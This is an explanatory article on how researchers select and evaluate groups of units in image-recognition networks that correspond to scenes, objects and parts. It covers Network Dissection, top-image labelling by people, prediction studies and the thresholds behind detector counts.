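# Selecting groups of neurons that correspond to scenes, objects and object parts in vision networks

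## Units, concepts and what it means to select a group

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label, such as "kitchen" or "bicycle". It does this through layers of units, and each unit computes numbers from the output of the previous layer. Training adjusts the units to make the final labels correct, but nobody decides in advance what a unit in a middle layer should respond to. After training, researchers find that some units respond to things people have words for, such as a lamp, a dog's head or a wheel. A thing of this kind is called a concept, and selecting a group means picking out the units in a layer that correspond to one concept. The selection can help explain why a network gave a particular answer, or suggest which units to switch off to change it.

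"Unit", "neuron", "filter" and "channel" mean much the same thing in this literature. "Group" has at least four meanings, and the groups they describe may contain different units.

### From pixels to activation maps

A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a block of learned weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input, and at each position it multiplies the values it covers by its weights and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero. The result is a grid of numbers, one for each position, with high values wherever the input resembles the pattern the filter has learned. This grid is the filter's activation map, and a unit in a convolutional network is one filter together with its map.

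AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet classification challenge of 2012, has five such layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. It is now outdated, but much of the early work on selecting units used it, so these numbers come up often. The maps get coarser with depth. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik note in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) that an image of 227 by 227 pixels is reduced to a 6 by 6 grid by the end of the fifth layer. That layer therefore describes a photograph with 256 maps of 36 values each.

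Each value on a map depends on a limited region of the photograph, called its receptive field. In AlexNet's first layer, this region is the size of the filter, 11 by 11 pixels. Each value in the second layer depends on a patch of first-layer values, so the field widens from layer to layer. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) fed the network crops around single objects, and a fifth-layer field covered most of an object. A peak on a fifth-layer map therefore gives a rough position and hardly any outline. The field is also always square, which suits a horse's leg badly, and whatever activated the unit may be well away from the field's centre.

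Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches and process them the way a language model processes words (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels yields N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches yields 196, in 14 rows of 14. Every layer has two steps. In self-attention, each patch takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. Then a small network processes each patch separately, using the same weights for every patch. Each neuron in this small network has one value per patch, and its 196 values, arranged in the order of the image, form a grid that can be read much like an activation map. The base model has 3,072 such neurons in each of its 12 layers.

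These neurons have no fixed receptive field. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the closest equivalent, which is how far across the image attention gathers information. In the lowest layers, some of the parallel attention operations already reached over most of the image while others stayed local, and the average distance grew with depth. A high value at the patch that shows a wheel may therefore depend partly on a road several patches away. The model also has one extra position that corresponds to no patch and is used to predict the final label.

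### Scenes, objects and parts

The networks in this field were trained mostly on two collections of photographs, ImageNet and Places. ImageNet centres on objects, and its usual version has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Places centres on scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts. One edition has 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and another has 1.6 million in 365. A network trained on Places never receives the label "lamp", yet *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit in one such network that detects table lamps. The training set also affects the detectors a network learns. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found weaker detectors of object parts in AlexNet when it was trained on Places than when it was trained on ImageNet.

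To check what a unit responds to, researchers need images in which somebody has marked the concept. A scene label covers the whole photograph, so a response anywhere in a picture of a kitchen falls within the "kitchen" label, whether the stove or the layout of the room caused it. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) could test only 682 of their 1,189 concepts for location, because the scenes and textures had labels only for whole images. When they compared concepts by the units that encode them, the nearest neighbours of "bedroom" were "headboard", "bed" and "pillow", with similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. A group of "bedroom" units may consist mostly of units that respond to beds, and image-level labels cannot show whether it does.

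An object label covers only some of the pixels, so a unit can fire on the right image but in the wrong place. Parts complicate this further because their pixels also belong to the object that contains them, so a unit that fires on bicycle wheels will earn some credit as a bicycle detector. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection in which a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) describes labels that tie each part to a particular object, and parts that have parts of their own. The overlap is more than an artefact of labelling, since *Zoom In*, an essay on tracing the connections between individual neurons, describes a car detector that the network composes from wheels and windows.

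Parts are also small. Across 105 kinds of part, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that AlexNet's filters tended to be better at detecting parts that were larger relative to their object, with a correlation of 0.7. Wheels were among the exceptions. They were small but well detected, probably because they are useful for telling vehicles from everything else.

### Measuring a match

Suppose a handful of photographs contains four wheels, and a unit fires at five places in them. In order of strength, the firings look like this:

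| Firing | Falls on | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wheel | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | wheel | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | dinner plate | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | wheel | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | wall clock | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Precision is the share of the firings that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the unit fires. Both depend on the threshold a firing must reach to count. If the threshold admits only the two strongest firings, precision is 1, but the unit misses half the wheels, so recall is 0.5. Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold by averaging precision over all levels of recall. In the example, AP is the average of the precision at each wheel found, with zero for the wheel on which the unit never fires. This gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69,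 which many papers write as 69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over several concepts.

The usual rule for deciding whether a firing "falls on" a wheel is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. If the wheel covers 100 pixels, the unit's region covers 80, and 60 of these lie on the wheel, the IoU is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept a detection if its IoU is at least 0.4. Other researchers use IoU to score a unit over a whole dataset, dividing the sum of the intersections across all images by the sum of the unions. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if this score exceeds 0.04. The 0.4 threshold applies to a single box and the 0.04 threshold to a whole dataset, so they can't be compared directly.

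How well a unit appears to detect a part also depends on how its response is converted into a region. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the best single fifth-layer filter for each part and measured an mAP of 6.1 when they used the raw receptive field as the detection. With the same filter responses, mAP rose to 19.0 when a trained correction moved and resized the box.

### Four things called a group

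One can select a group for a concept such as "wheel" by scoring every unit in a layer separately and keeping all those that score above a threshold, as Network Dissection does with labelled pixels. The group is then a list of individual wheel detectors, like the bicycle-wheel detector that Bau and colleagues show in a network for classifying objects. Its members may well duplicate one another, which is why Zhou and colleagues distinguish the number of units that detect something from the number of different concepts they detect. When a unit scores above the threshold for several concepts, Zhou and colleagues give it only the best-scoring label, so a unit that matches "bicycle" slightly better than "wheel" is left out of the wheel group.

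A subset that detects wheels jointly can differ from a list of the best individual filters, because its members only have to complement each other. One might detect wheels seen from the side and another the narrow ellipses of wheels seen at an angle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched for the subset of filters whose pooled detections reach the highest AP. For bicycle wheels in the fifth layer, the best single filter scored 57.1 and a subset of 16 scored 6.1 points higher. Over all parts, 57% of the filters in the chosen subsets were missing from an equally long list of the individually best ones. The subset is also not unique. Ten searches for car wheels, each from a different random start, returned 16 filters on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, but reached nearly the same AP, so whether a given filter is selected depends partly on the random start.

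In a weighted combination every unit in the layer can take part, to a degree. Fong and Vedaldi compute, for each position in an image x,

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

Here A_k is the activation map of unit k, and T_k is a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. The bracket equals 1 where A_k exceeds T_k and 0 elsewhere. The weights w_k are learned from labelled pixels, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position counts as wheel if M exceeds one half, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. Weights can be negative, so a unit can contribute by responding to things that are not wheels. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a sparse version with 16 non-zero weights as a baseline,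 alongside the single filter and the full set.

The direction defined by the weights also depends on the task. Fong and Vedaldi found that the concepts nearest to "wheel" were "bicycle" and "motorbike" when the weights were used to outline wheels in the image, but "headlight" and "car" when they were used only to detect whether a wheel was present.

Finally, one can show the network photographs with wheels and photographs without, average each unit's response over each set, and keep the units with the largest difference between the two averages. This contrast is called a localizer, and it doesn't require outlines of the wheels. But the selected group depends on the second set. If that set shows open sky, the group will include units for roads and metal frames as well as units for wheels, and using photographs of round plates instead will change the selection.

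The unit in the table above that seems to respond to round things shows how much the four ways of selecting units can differ. Scored by itself, it may fail because its precision is too low. A joint subset could still include it if it detects wheels that the other units miss. A weighted combination might give it a positive weight and offset that with negative weights on plate and clock units. A contrast would select it as long as the comparison photographs contained nothing round.

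### A few dedicated units or many shared ones

All these procedures relate to an older question in neuroscience about whether single cells can represent specific things. Some neuroscientists conjectured that the brain has cells that respond only to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. The alternative is a distributed code, in which the thing is identified by a pattern across many cells rather than by any single cell. Researchers now debate the same question about artificial networks, but they don't agree on the terms. As *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) recounts, some report true grandmother cells, others report object detectors that fall short of that, and others stress how distributed the code is.

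Agrawal and colleagues tested for grandmother cells using average precision (AP). A grandmother cell for cats would fire on all cats and on nothing else, so it would have high recall and high precision, and therefore a high AP. In AlexNet's fifth layer, they found filters roughly like this for only a few of 20 object classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. They then measured how many of the layer's 256 filters a simple classifier needs. For "person", one filter gave half of the full set's performance and 15 gave 90% of it. For "sofa", reaching those levels took 25 and 100 filters. They also found little overlap between the 50 most useful filters for each class, and took this as more evidence for a distributed code. That inference is shaky, because a concept can occupy many units and still share few of them with other concepts.

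It helps to ask separately how many units a concept needs and how many concepts a unit helps represent, as Fong and Vedaldi do. They argue that a layer has far fewer units than a complex scene has concepts, so combinations of units must represent some of them. This assumes that the network encodes all those concepts, but their measurements also suggest that combinations matter. In AlexNet's fifth layer, a learned weighted combination of filters outlined the concept at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts. Concepts also commonly shared filters. For example, one filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

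Bau and colleagues found evidence against this by replacing the 256 units of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They made the mixtures with a rotation, which loses no information and which later layers could undo. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units, whereas they should have matched about as many if single units had no special status. Zhou and colleagues later retrained the upper layers on both versions and got nearly the same accuracy, 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the mixtures, so the network does not need its units to align with concepts in order to classify.

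The two results are compatible because they compare a single unit with different kinds of mixture. A single unit matches concepts far better than a random mixture does, but a mixture with weights trained for one concept usually matches that concept even better.

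## What people see in the images that activate a unit most

The most direct way to find the units for a concept is to look at the images that activate them. A researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, keeps those that activate a given unit most strongly, and asks people what the photographs have in common. Units that receive the same name form a group. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this for two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on the object categories of ImageNet and the other on the scene categories of Places. Differences between the two networks' units therefore probably came from the training images and labels. Researchers still name units in much the same way.

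### Which objects the scene network relied on

Before examining units, Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of a photograph the scene network needed to classify it correctly. They took a photograph that the network classified correctly, divided it into segments, and removed the segment whose loss lowered the score for the correct scene least. They repeated this until the network got the scene wrong, which left roughly the minimum needed for a correct classification. To identify the objects that remained, they ran the same procedure on photographs from SUN, a collection in which people have outlined and named the objects. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs, the wall in only 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstore photographs, paintings in 81% of those of art galleries and carousels in 75% of those of amusement parks.

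The network's answers therefore depended heavily on a few informative objects. This doesn't show that any single unit detects beds, because the network could represent beds across many units.

### Locating what activates a unit

A photograph alone does not show which part of it activated a unit, and the receptive fields of the later layers are too large to identify that part. Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, widens these fields further, to 195 by 195 pixels after the fifth layer.

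Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the region that affects a unit's activation in practice. They made about 5,000 copies of each of the unit's top images, each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels in a different place. If a patch changed the activation a lot, the unit depended on the pixels it covered. They mapped these changes for each image, centred each map on the unit's peak, and averaged the maps. The table gives the side of the resulting square in pixels.

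| Layer | Calculated from the architecture | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| 2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| 5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the fifth layer, the measured receptive field is about a seventh the area of the calculated one, so it is more likely to contain a lamp or a head than half a room.

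### Naming the units

Zhou and colleagues used these fields to cut out the region of each top image where the unit was active. They showed the 60 strongest examples for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers included three images with strongly negative scores in each set, which workers had to reject before submitting their answers.

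A unit's precision is the share of its top images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the comparison of levels covers only those units. In both networks, colours and simple elements were more common themes in the first two layers, while objects and scenes were more common in the fourth and fifth. The object-trained network had more units for object parts, with the largest share around the fourth layer. The scene-trained network had more units for whole objects and for scenes, although its training included no object labels. In its fifth layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Some of the other 115 may respond to textures or parts, or may not be fully trained.

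Units that share a name also form a group. Fifteen fifth-layer units in the scene network detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. In the object network, 15 units detected dogs and several more detected dogs' legs or bodies. A group can therefore contain units that complement each other, even though the procedure evaluates each unit separately.

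### Why scene labels lead to object detectors

Zhou and colleagues base their explanation on how things are arranged. The parts of a face are always in the same places, so a network can divide a face in many ways that work equally well, and few of these will match the parts that people name. But the arrangement of furniture varies from room to room. A unit that responded only to a bed with a lamp to its left would miss many bedrooms. Separate bed and lamp detectors work for any arrangement, and the lamp detector is also useful for living rooms.

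If the network forms object detectors because they help it recognise scenes, the objects with the most detectors should be those that best distinguish one scene from another. Alternatively, the network may form detectors for whatever appears most often. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of units for each object and how often the object appears in SUN. The correlation rose to 0.84 when they replaced frequency with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative. That favours usefulness over frequency, but it is a correlation across object names, which came from workers looking at the images that activated each unit most. Changing the scene labels while keeping the same photographs would be a stronger test.

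### What the top images leave out

Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show a lamp, and two units look like lamp detectors.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps among its 60 strongest responses | 57 | 57 |
| Photographs on which it fires | 400 | 1,000 |
| Of these, photographs with a lamp | 360 | 200 |
| Precision in the top 60 | 95% | 95% |
| Precision over all firings | 90% | 20% |
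| Recall | 72% | 40% |

A worker who sees only the top 60 images cannot tell the units apart, even though four out of five of Unit B's firings have nothing to do with lamps and it misses most of the lamps in the collection. The top images show how precise a unit is for its strongest responses. They give almost no information about its weaker responses, and none about the lamps it misses.

Top images also can't show that a name is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a unit that fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" is the right name, but "animal" fits all three top images just as well and gets the same perfect score. (They call this score recall because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's firing. In the terms used here it is precision.) To test scores, they took each unit's correct concept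 and added its label to random images until twice as many images had it. A sound score should fall, but the score based on top images did not fall for any unit, because extra labels can only add hits. The 75% threshold in the study of scene networks has the same weakness, since a worker who writes "furniture" instead of "lamp" will find fewer exceptions.

This causes two kinds of error when selecting a group. The lamp group includes unit B, which adds 800 irrelevant firings. And a unit that responds most strongly to mushrooms and somewhat less to lamps is named "mushroom" and left out, even if it fires on lamps that no other unit responds to.

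Which images activate a unit most depends on whether the photographs are ranked by the mean of the unit's activation map or by its maximum. The mean favours photographs that the concept fills, such as a kitchen scene, while the maximum can also pick out a photograph with a small wheel in a corner. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), workers rated descriptions against the ten images with the highest mean, on a scale from 1 to 5, although ranking by the maximum would probably have suited one of the competing methods better.

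### Asking people to predict the response

Researchers have also tested whether top images convey what a unit does by asking people to predict its response to new images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old and has 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million parameters. Their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

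Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none of the newer ones beat GoogLeNet. In every network, synthetic images, which a program optimises to activate the unit, helped less than photographs.

In the main experiment, the two new photographs also came from the extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two of the networks with less extreme pairs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, a level that only one image in a hundred exceeds. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. The units people predicted well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted well in the harder versions. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the harder photographs did not come from a separate mode of the unit's behaviour. Top images are therefore much less useful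 for predicting a unit's responses below the extremes, even where those responses are still strong.

Participants may reach part of the 80% without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have had to guess. They still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and in 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the least activating images. ResNet-50 had the higher original score, 83% against 80%, but the transformer ranks higher when these baselines are subtracted, with a margin of about 27 points against 23.

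Colin and colleagues then removed the second photograph from the task. Participants studied nine strongly activating images with heatmaps and a synthetic image, then either clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The study tested six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. It used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the networks' own units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set.

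Participants' clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, where 50 is chance, and between 71 and about 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size class trained on captions or without labels. Features that responded in a small region were easier to locate, with a correlation of 0.91, though across only six networks. Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network for which their clicks were worst, so a rater's confidence is a poor reason to include a unit in a group.

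### Rating images from the whole range

The obvious remedy, having people label images from a unit's whole activation range and not just the top, is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a description fits a unit by correlating the unit's activation with the presence of the concept across all images. Labelling a full set of 50,000 images for one unit and one description, with three workers per image, would cost about $600.

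A random sample is cheaper but wasteful. If lizards appear in 1% of the images, a sample of 90 will contain no lizard about 40% of the time, and then there is nothing to correlate. Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling instead, which means that they draw the informative images more often and correct for it afterwards. The correlation is an average of products,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

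where ã_i is the unit's activation on image i, and c̃_i is the concept's presence there, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images with a large product matter most. The workers haven't labelled anything yet, so SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplies a rough guess of c̃_i. The probability q_i of drawing an image is roughly proportional to the size of the guessed product. The estimate from a sample S of n images is then

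$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

so an image that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under equal chances counts only a tenth as much. This reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about 30 times fewer images.

The other problem is that workers make mistakes, on about 13% of images in a trial. With 500 lizards among 50,000 images, that error rate would produce 435 correct ticks and 6,435 false ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings by Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how likely the concept was beforehand. If two workers both tick an image, each tick multiplies the odds of a lizard by 0.87/0.13, so together they raise the odds from 1:99 to about 45:99, a probability of 31%. A majority vote would have treated the image as certainly a lizard. If SigLIP had already put the probability at 50%, the same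 two ticks would raise it to 98%. Starting from SigLIP's estimates, this method needed about a fifth as many ratings as the alternatives.

Together, the two savings cut the cost of a large comparison from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The comparison covered 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, and five automatic methods each gave one simple description per unit. In the table below, the columns for the two networks use the workers' ratings with the same starting probability for every image. The overall average also includes results that use SigLIP's guess as the starting probability.

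| Method | Source of the description | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | concept that best fits the whole range of activations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matching by an image-and-text model | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | language model that can run its own tests | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | best-fitting class label | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
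| Describe-and-Dissect | language models applied to the top images | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations, which scored highest, is the only method that fits the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the language-model methods did worse partly because they focus on the most activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific. But the winning version of Linear Explanations also gets its labels from SigLIP, the model that helped select the images and, in half of the results, set the starting probabilities. With equal starting probabilities it still leads, though on the transformer its lead of 0.028 over CLIP-Dissect is not much larger than the standard error of either score (0.018 and 0.016).

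All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Worker errors explain some of this, and a single concept may not be enough to describe a unit that responds to several things. Even so, a short name is a poor description of most of what these units do.

Some researchers replace the workers with language models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) have one model caption the patches of each image. A language model infers a concept from the captions and activations for five strongly activating images. A language model then uses the concept to predict the activations on ten more images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. This score did not correlate with the standard measures of how interpretable a sparse autoencoder's features are, nor did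 those measures correlate with one another. However, five of the ten test images are also among those that activate the unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the source of the pet example, tested this kind of half-and-half sample by adding false labels to a concept. The correlation fell for only about 60% of units, compared with 99.9% with uniform sampling.

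## Scoring units against labelled pixels

Network Dissection uses photographs in which people have already outlined the concepts, so it needs no new human judgement of the units. A program scores every unit in a layer against every concept across the whole collection, and these scores determine the groups of units.

### From activation maps to groups

Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections of labelled images into one, called Broden.

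| Category | Classes | Average number of images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Objects, parts and materials are labelled by outline, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program also assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

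The procedure needs no training. It runs every image x through the network and records the activation map of each unit k. It then sets a threshold T_k for each unit so that the unit's activation exceeds T_k at 0.5% of all positions across the images. Every unit is therefore active over about the same total area, whether its raw activations are large or small.

An activation map is much coarser than the outlines, so the program enlarges it to the size of the labelled image. It places each value at the centre of its receptive field and fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values (bilinear interpolation). The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k form the unit's region M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, the unit's score for that concept is

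$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the vertical bars count pixels. Suppose the collection consists of three photographs:

| Photograph | Lamp pixels | Active pixels | Shared | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lamp, partly found | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Small lamp, missed | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| No lamp, unit fires on a mushroom | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
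| Sum | 2,200 | 2,300 | 1,000 | 3,500 |

The unit's IoU for "lamp" is 1,000 / 3,500, or about 0.29. Without the mushroom it would be 0.37. Without the small lamp it would be 0.30, so missing a small object lowers a unit's IoU very little.

Units that score above the 0.04 cut-off and share a best-scoring label form a group. MIT CSAIL published a list of these groups for a scene-trained AlexNet, saved late in training. In the network's fifth layer, 99 of the 256 units pass the cut-off, and they cover 61 concepts. Of these 99 units, 51 match objects, five match scenes, four match parts, and the other 39 match textures, materials or a colour. The largest groups are the six tree units, the five grass units and the five units for a grid texture. A car unit has the highest score in the layer, 0.19, and the only wheel unit scores 0.12.

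The cut-off affects the groups considerably. Two units with "ceiling" as their best label pass, but six others score too low. For "building", one unit passes and five do not. One unit's best label is "lamp", but its score, which rounds to 0.04, is just below the cut-off, so this layer has no lamp group. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the method scores each unit separately, so it will not identify units that represent a concept only jointly.

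### What the two thresholds allow

Whether a cut-off of 0.04 is very low depends on the size of the concept. The limits below are calculated from the two thresholds and are not results that Bau and colleagues report.

Suppose a unit is active on a share a = 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers a share c. The unit does best when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one. The shared area is then the smaller of a and c, and the area covered together is the larger, so

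$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(a, c)}{\max(a, c)}$$

Suppose a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers a share c. Their intersection over union is at most c / 0.5% if the concept is smaller than the mask, and at most 0.5% / c if it is larger. A unit can therefore exceed the 0.04 threshold only for concepts that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels.

Within the range, the same arithmetic gives the pixel-level precision and recall that a unit needs. If the shared area is I, then I / (a + c − I) > 0.04 implies I > 0.04(a + c) / 1.04.

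| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |

The cut-off is therefore lenient for concepts that cover around 0.5% of the pixels and strict for very common ones. A unit can count as a detector of a medium-sized object even if more than 90% of its active area lies outside that object. This is still far better than chance, since a randomly placed region would have a precision of only 0.5%. Units for widespread concepts such as buildings or ceilings need much higher precision, which may be why so many of them in the MIT CSAIL list miss the cut-off.

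Precision is low in practice too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured it in the last layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. On average, only 14% of a unit's active area lay on the concept that Network Dissection had assigned to it, and the unit covered 15% of that concept's area. Part of the shortfall arises because a unit's coarse activation map spills over the edges of objects when it is enlarged to the size of the image.

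The limits shift because the sums in the IoU formula run only over images that have at least one label of the concept's category. Suppose a third of the images have part labels. If a unit fires equally often in all images, it is active on 0.5% of the counted pixels, and the limits of 0.02% and 12.5% apply to that third. If it fires only in that third, it is active on 1.5% of the counted pixels, and the limits rise to 0.06% and 37.5%. Firing in the other images doesn't lower the unit's score, so a wheel unit that also fires on spiral patterns in the texture images, which have no part labels, gets the same wheel score as one that doesn't.

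The low cut-off makes it easy for units to match scenes. With 468 scene classes, an average scene fills about 0.21% of the pixels that count. A unit active on 0.5% of those pixels passes if it covers about 13% of the area of the scene's photographs, and nearly 95% of its active area may then lie in other scenes. A unit that responds to stoves could cover enough of the kitchen photographs to pass as a match for "kitchen". High scores are harder to reach for colours. Eleven colours share all the pixels, so an average colour covers 9%, and a unit active on 0.5% of the pixels scores only 0.055 even if its active area lies entirely within that colour.

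Changing the activation threshold shifts the range of concept sizes that a unit can match. Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.25% and 4%. Stricter values yielded fewer objects, and looser ones yielded more colours, textures and large regions. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, yet both matched "brown" best at looser thresholds. They conclude that a strict threshold is needed to see what a unit specifically selects. But part of the change follows from arithmetic. At 0.25%, a unit can qualify as a detector of concepts that cover between 0.01% and 6.25% of the pixels. At 4%, the range is 0.16% to 100%, which includes every large concept.

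Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using the counts to compare networks, but which units in a layer qualify as lamp units still depends on the cut-off.

### Whether people accept the labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches that strongly activate a unit, along with a word or phrase, and asked whether the text described most of the patches. Some labels came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the unit's top images, but the raters did not know which. The comparison covered only units with a human description that raters had already confirmed. In the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, 194 of the 256 units met this condition. Zhou and colleagues break the results down by kind of concept, and the table shows the main kinds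 in that layer.

| Kind of unit | Units | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| All, including colours and materials | 194 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do fairly well for scenes, objects and parts, though the lead for scenes is about one unit in 21. They do badly for textures. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's small vocabulary of colours and textures.

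Sometimes the human description and the automatic label differ but are both reasonable. For one unit, the human description was "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk". For another, people saw windows where the program matched a chequered texture. Someone selecting window units would include that second unit if they used the human description, but not if they used the automatic label.

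Like other tests based on top images, this one misses errors in a unit's weaker responses, so an acceptance rate of 71% is compatible with a pixel precision of 14%. It also leaves out units without a confirmed human description, whose automatic labels might be misleading.

### How training changes the detectors

Colour and texture detectors dominate AlexNet's first two layers, while more object and part detectors appear in the fifth, as in the study with human descriptions. Training on scenes again produced more detectors than training on objects, this time in deeper networks as well. Zhou and colleagues ranked the architectures by the number of distinct concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They note that this count may favour large networks. Relative to the number of units, VGG ranked highest.

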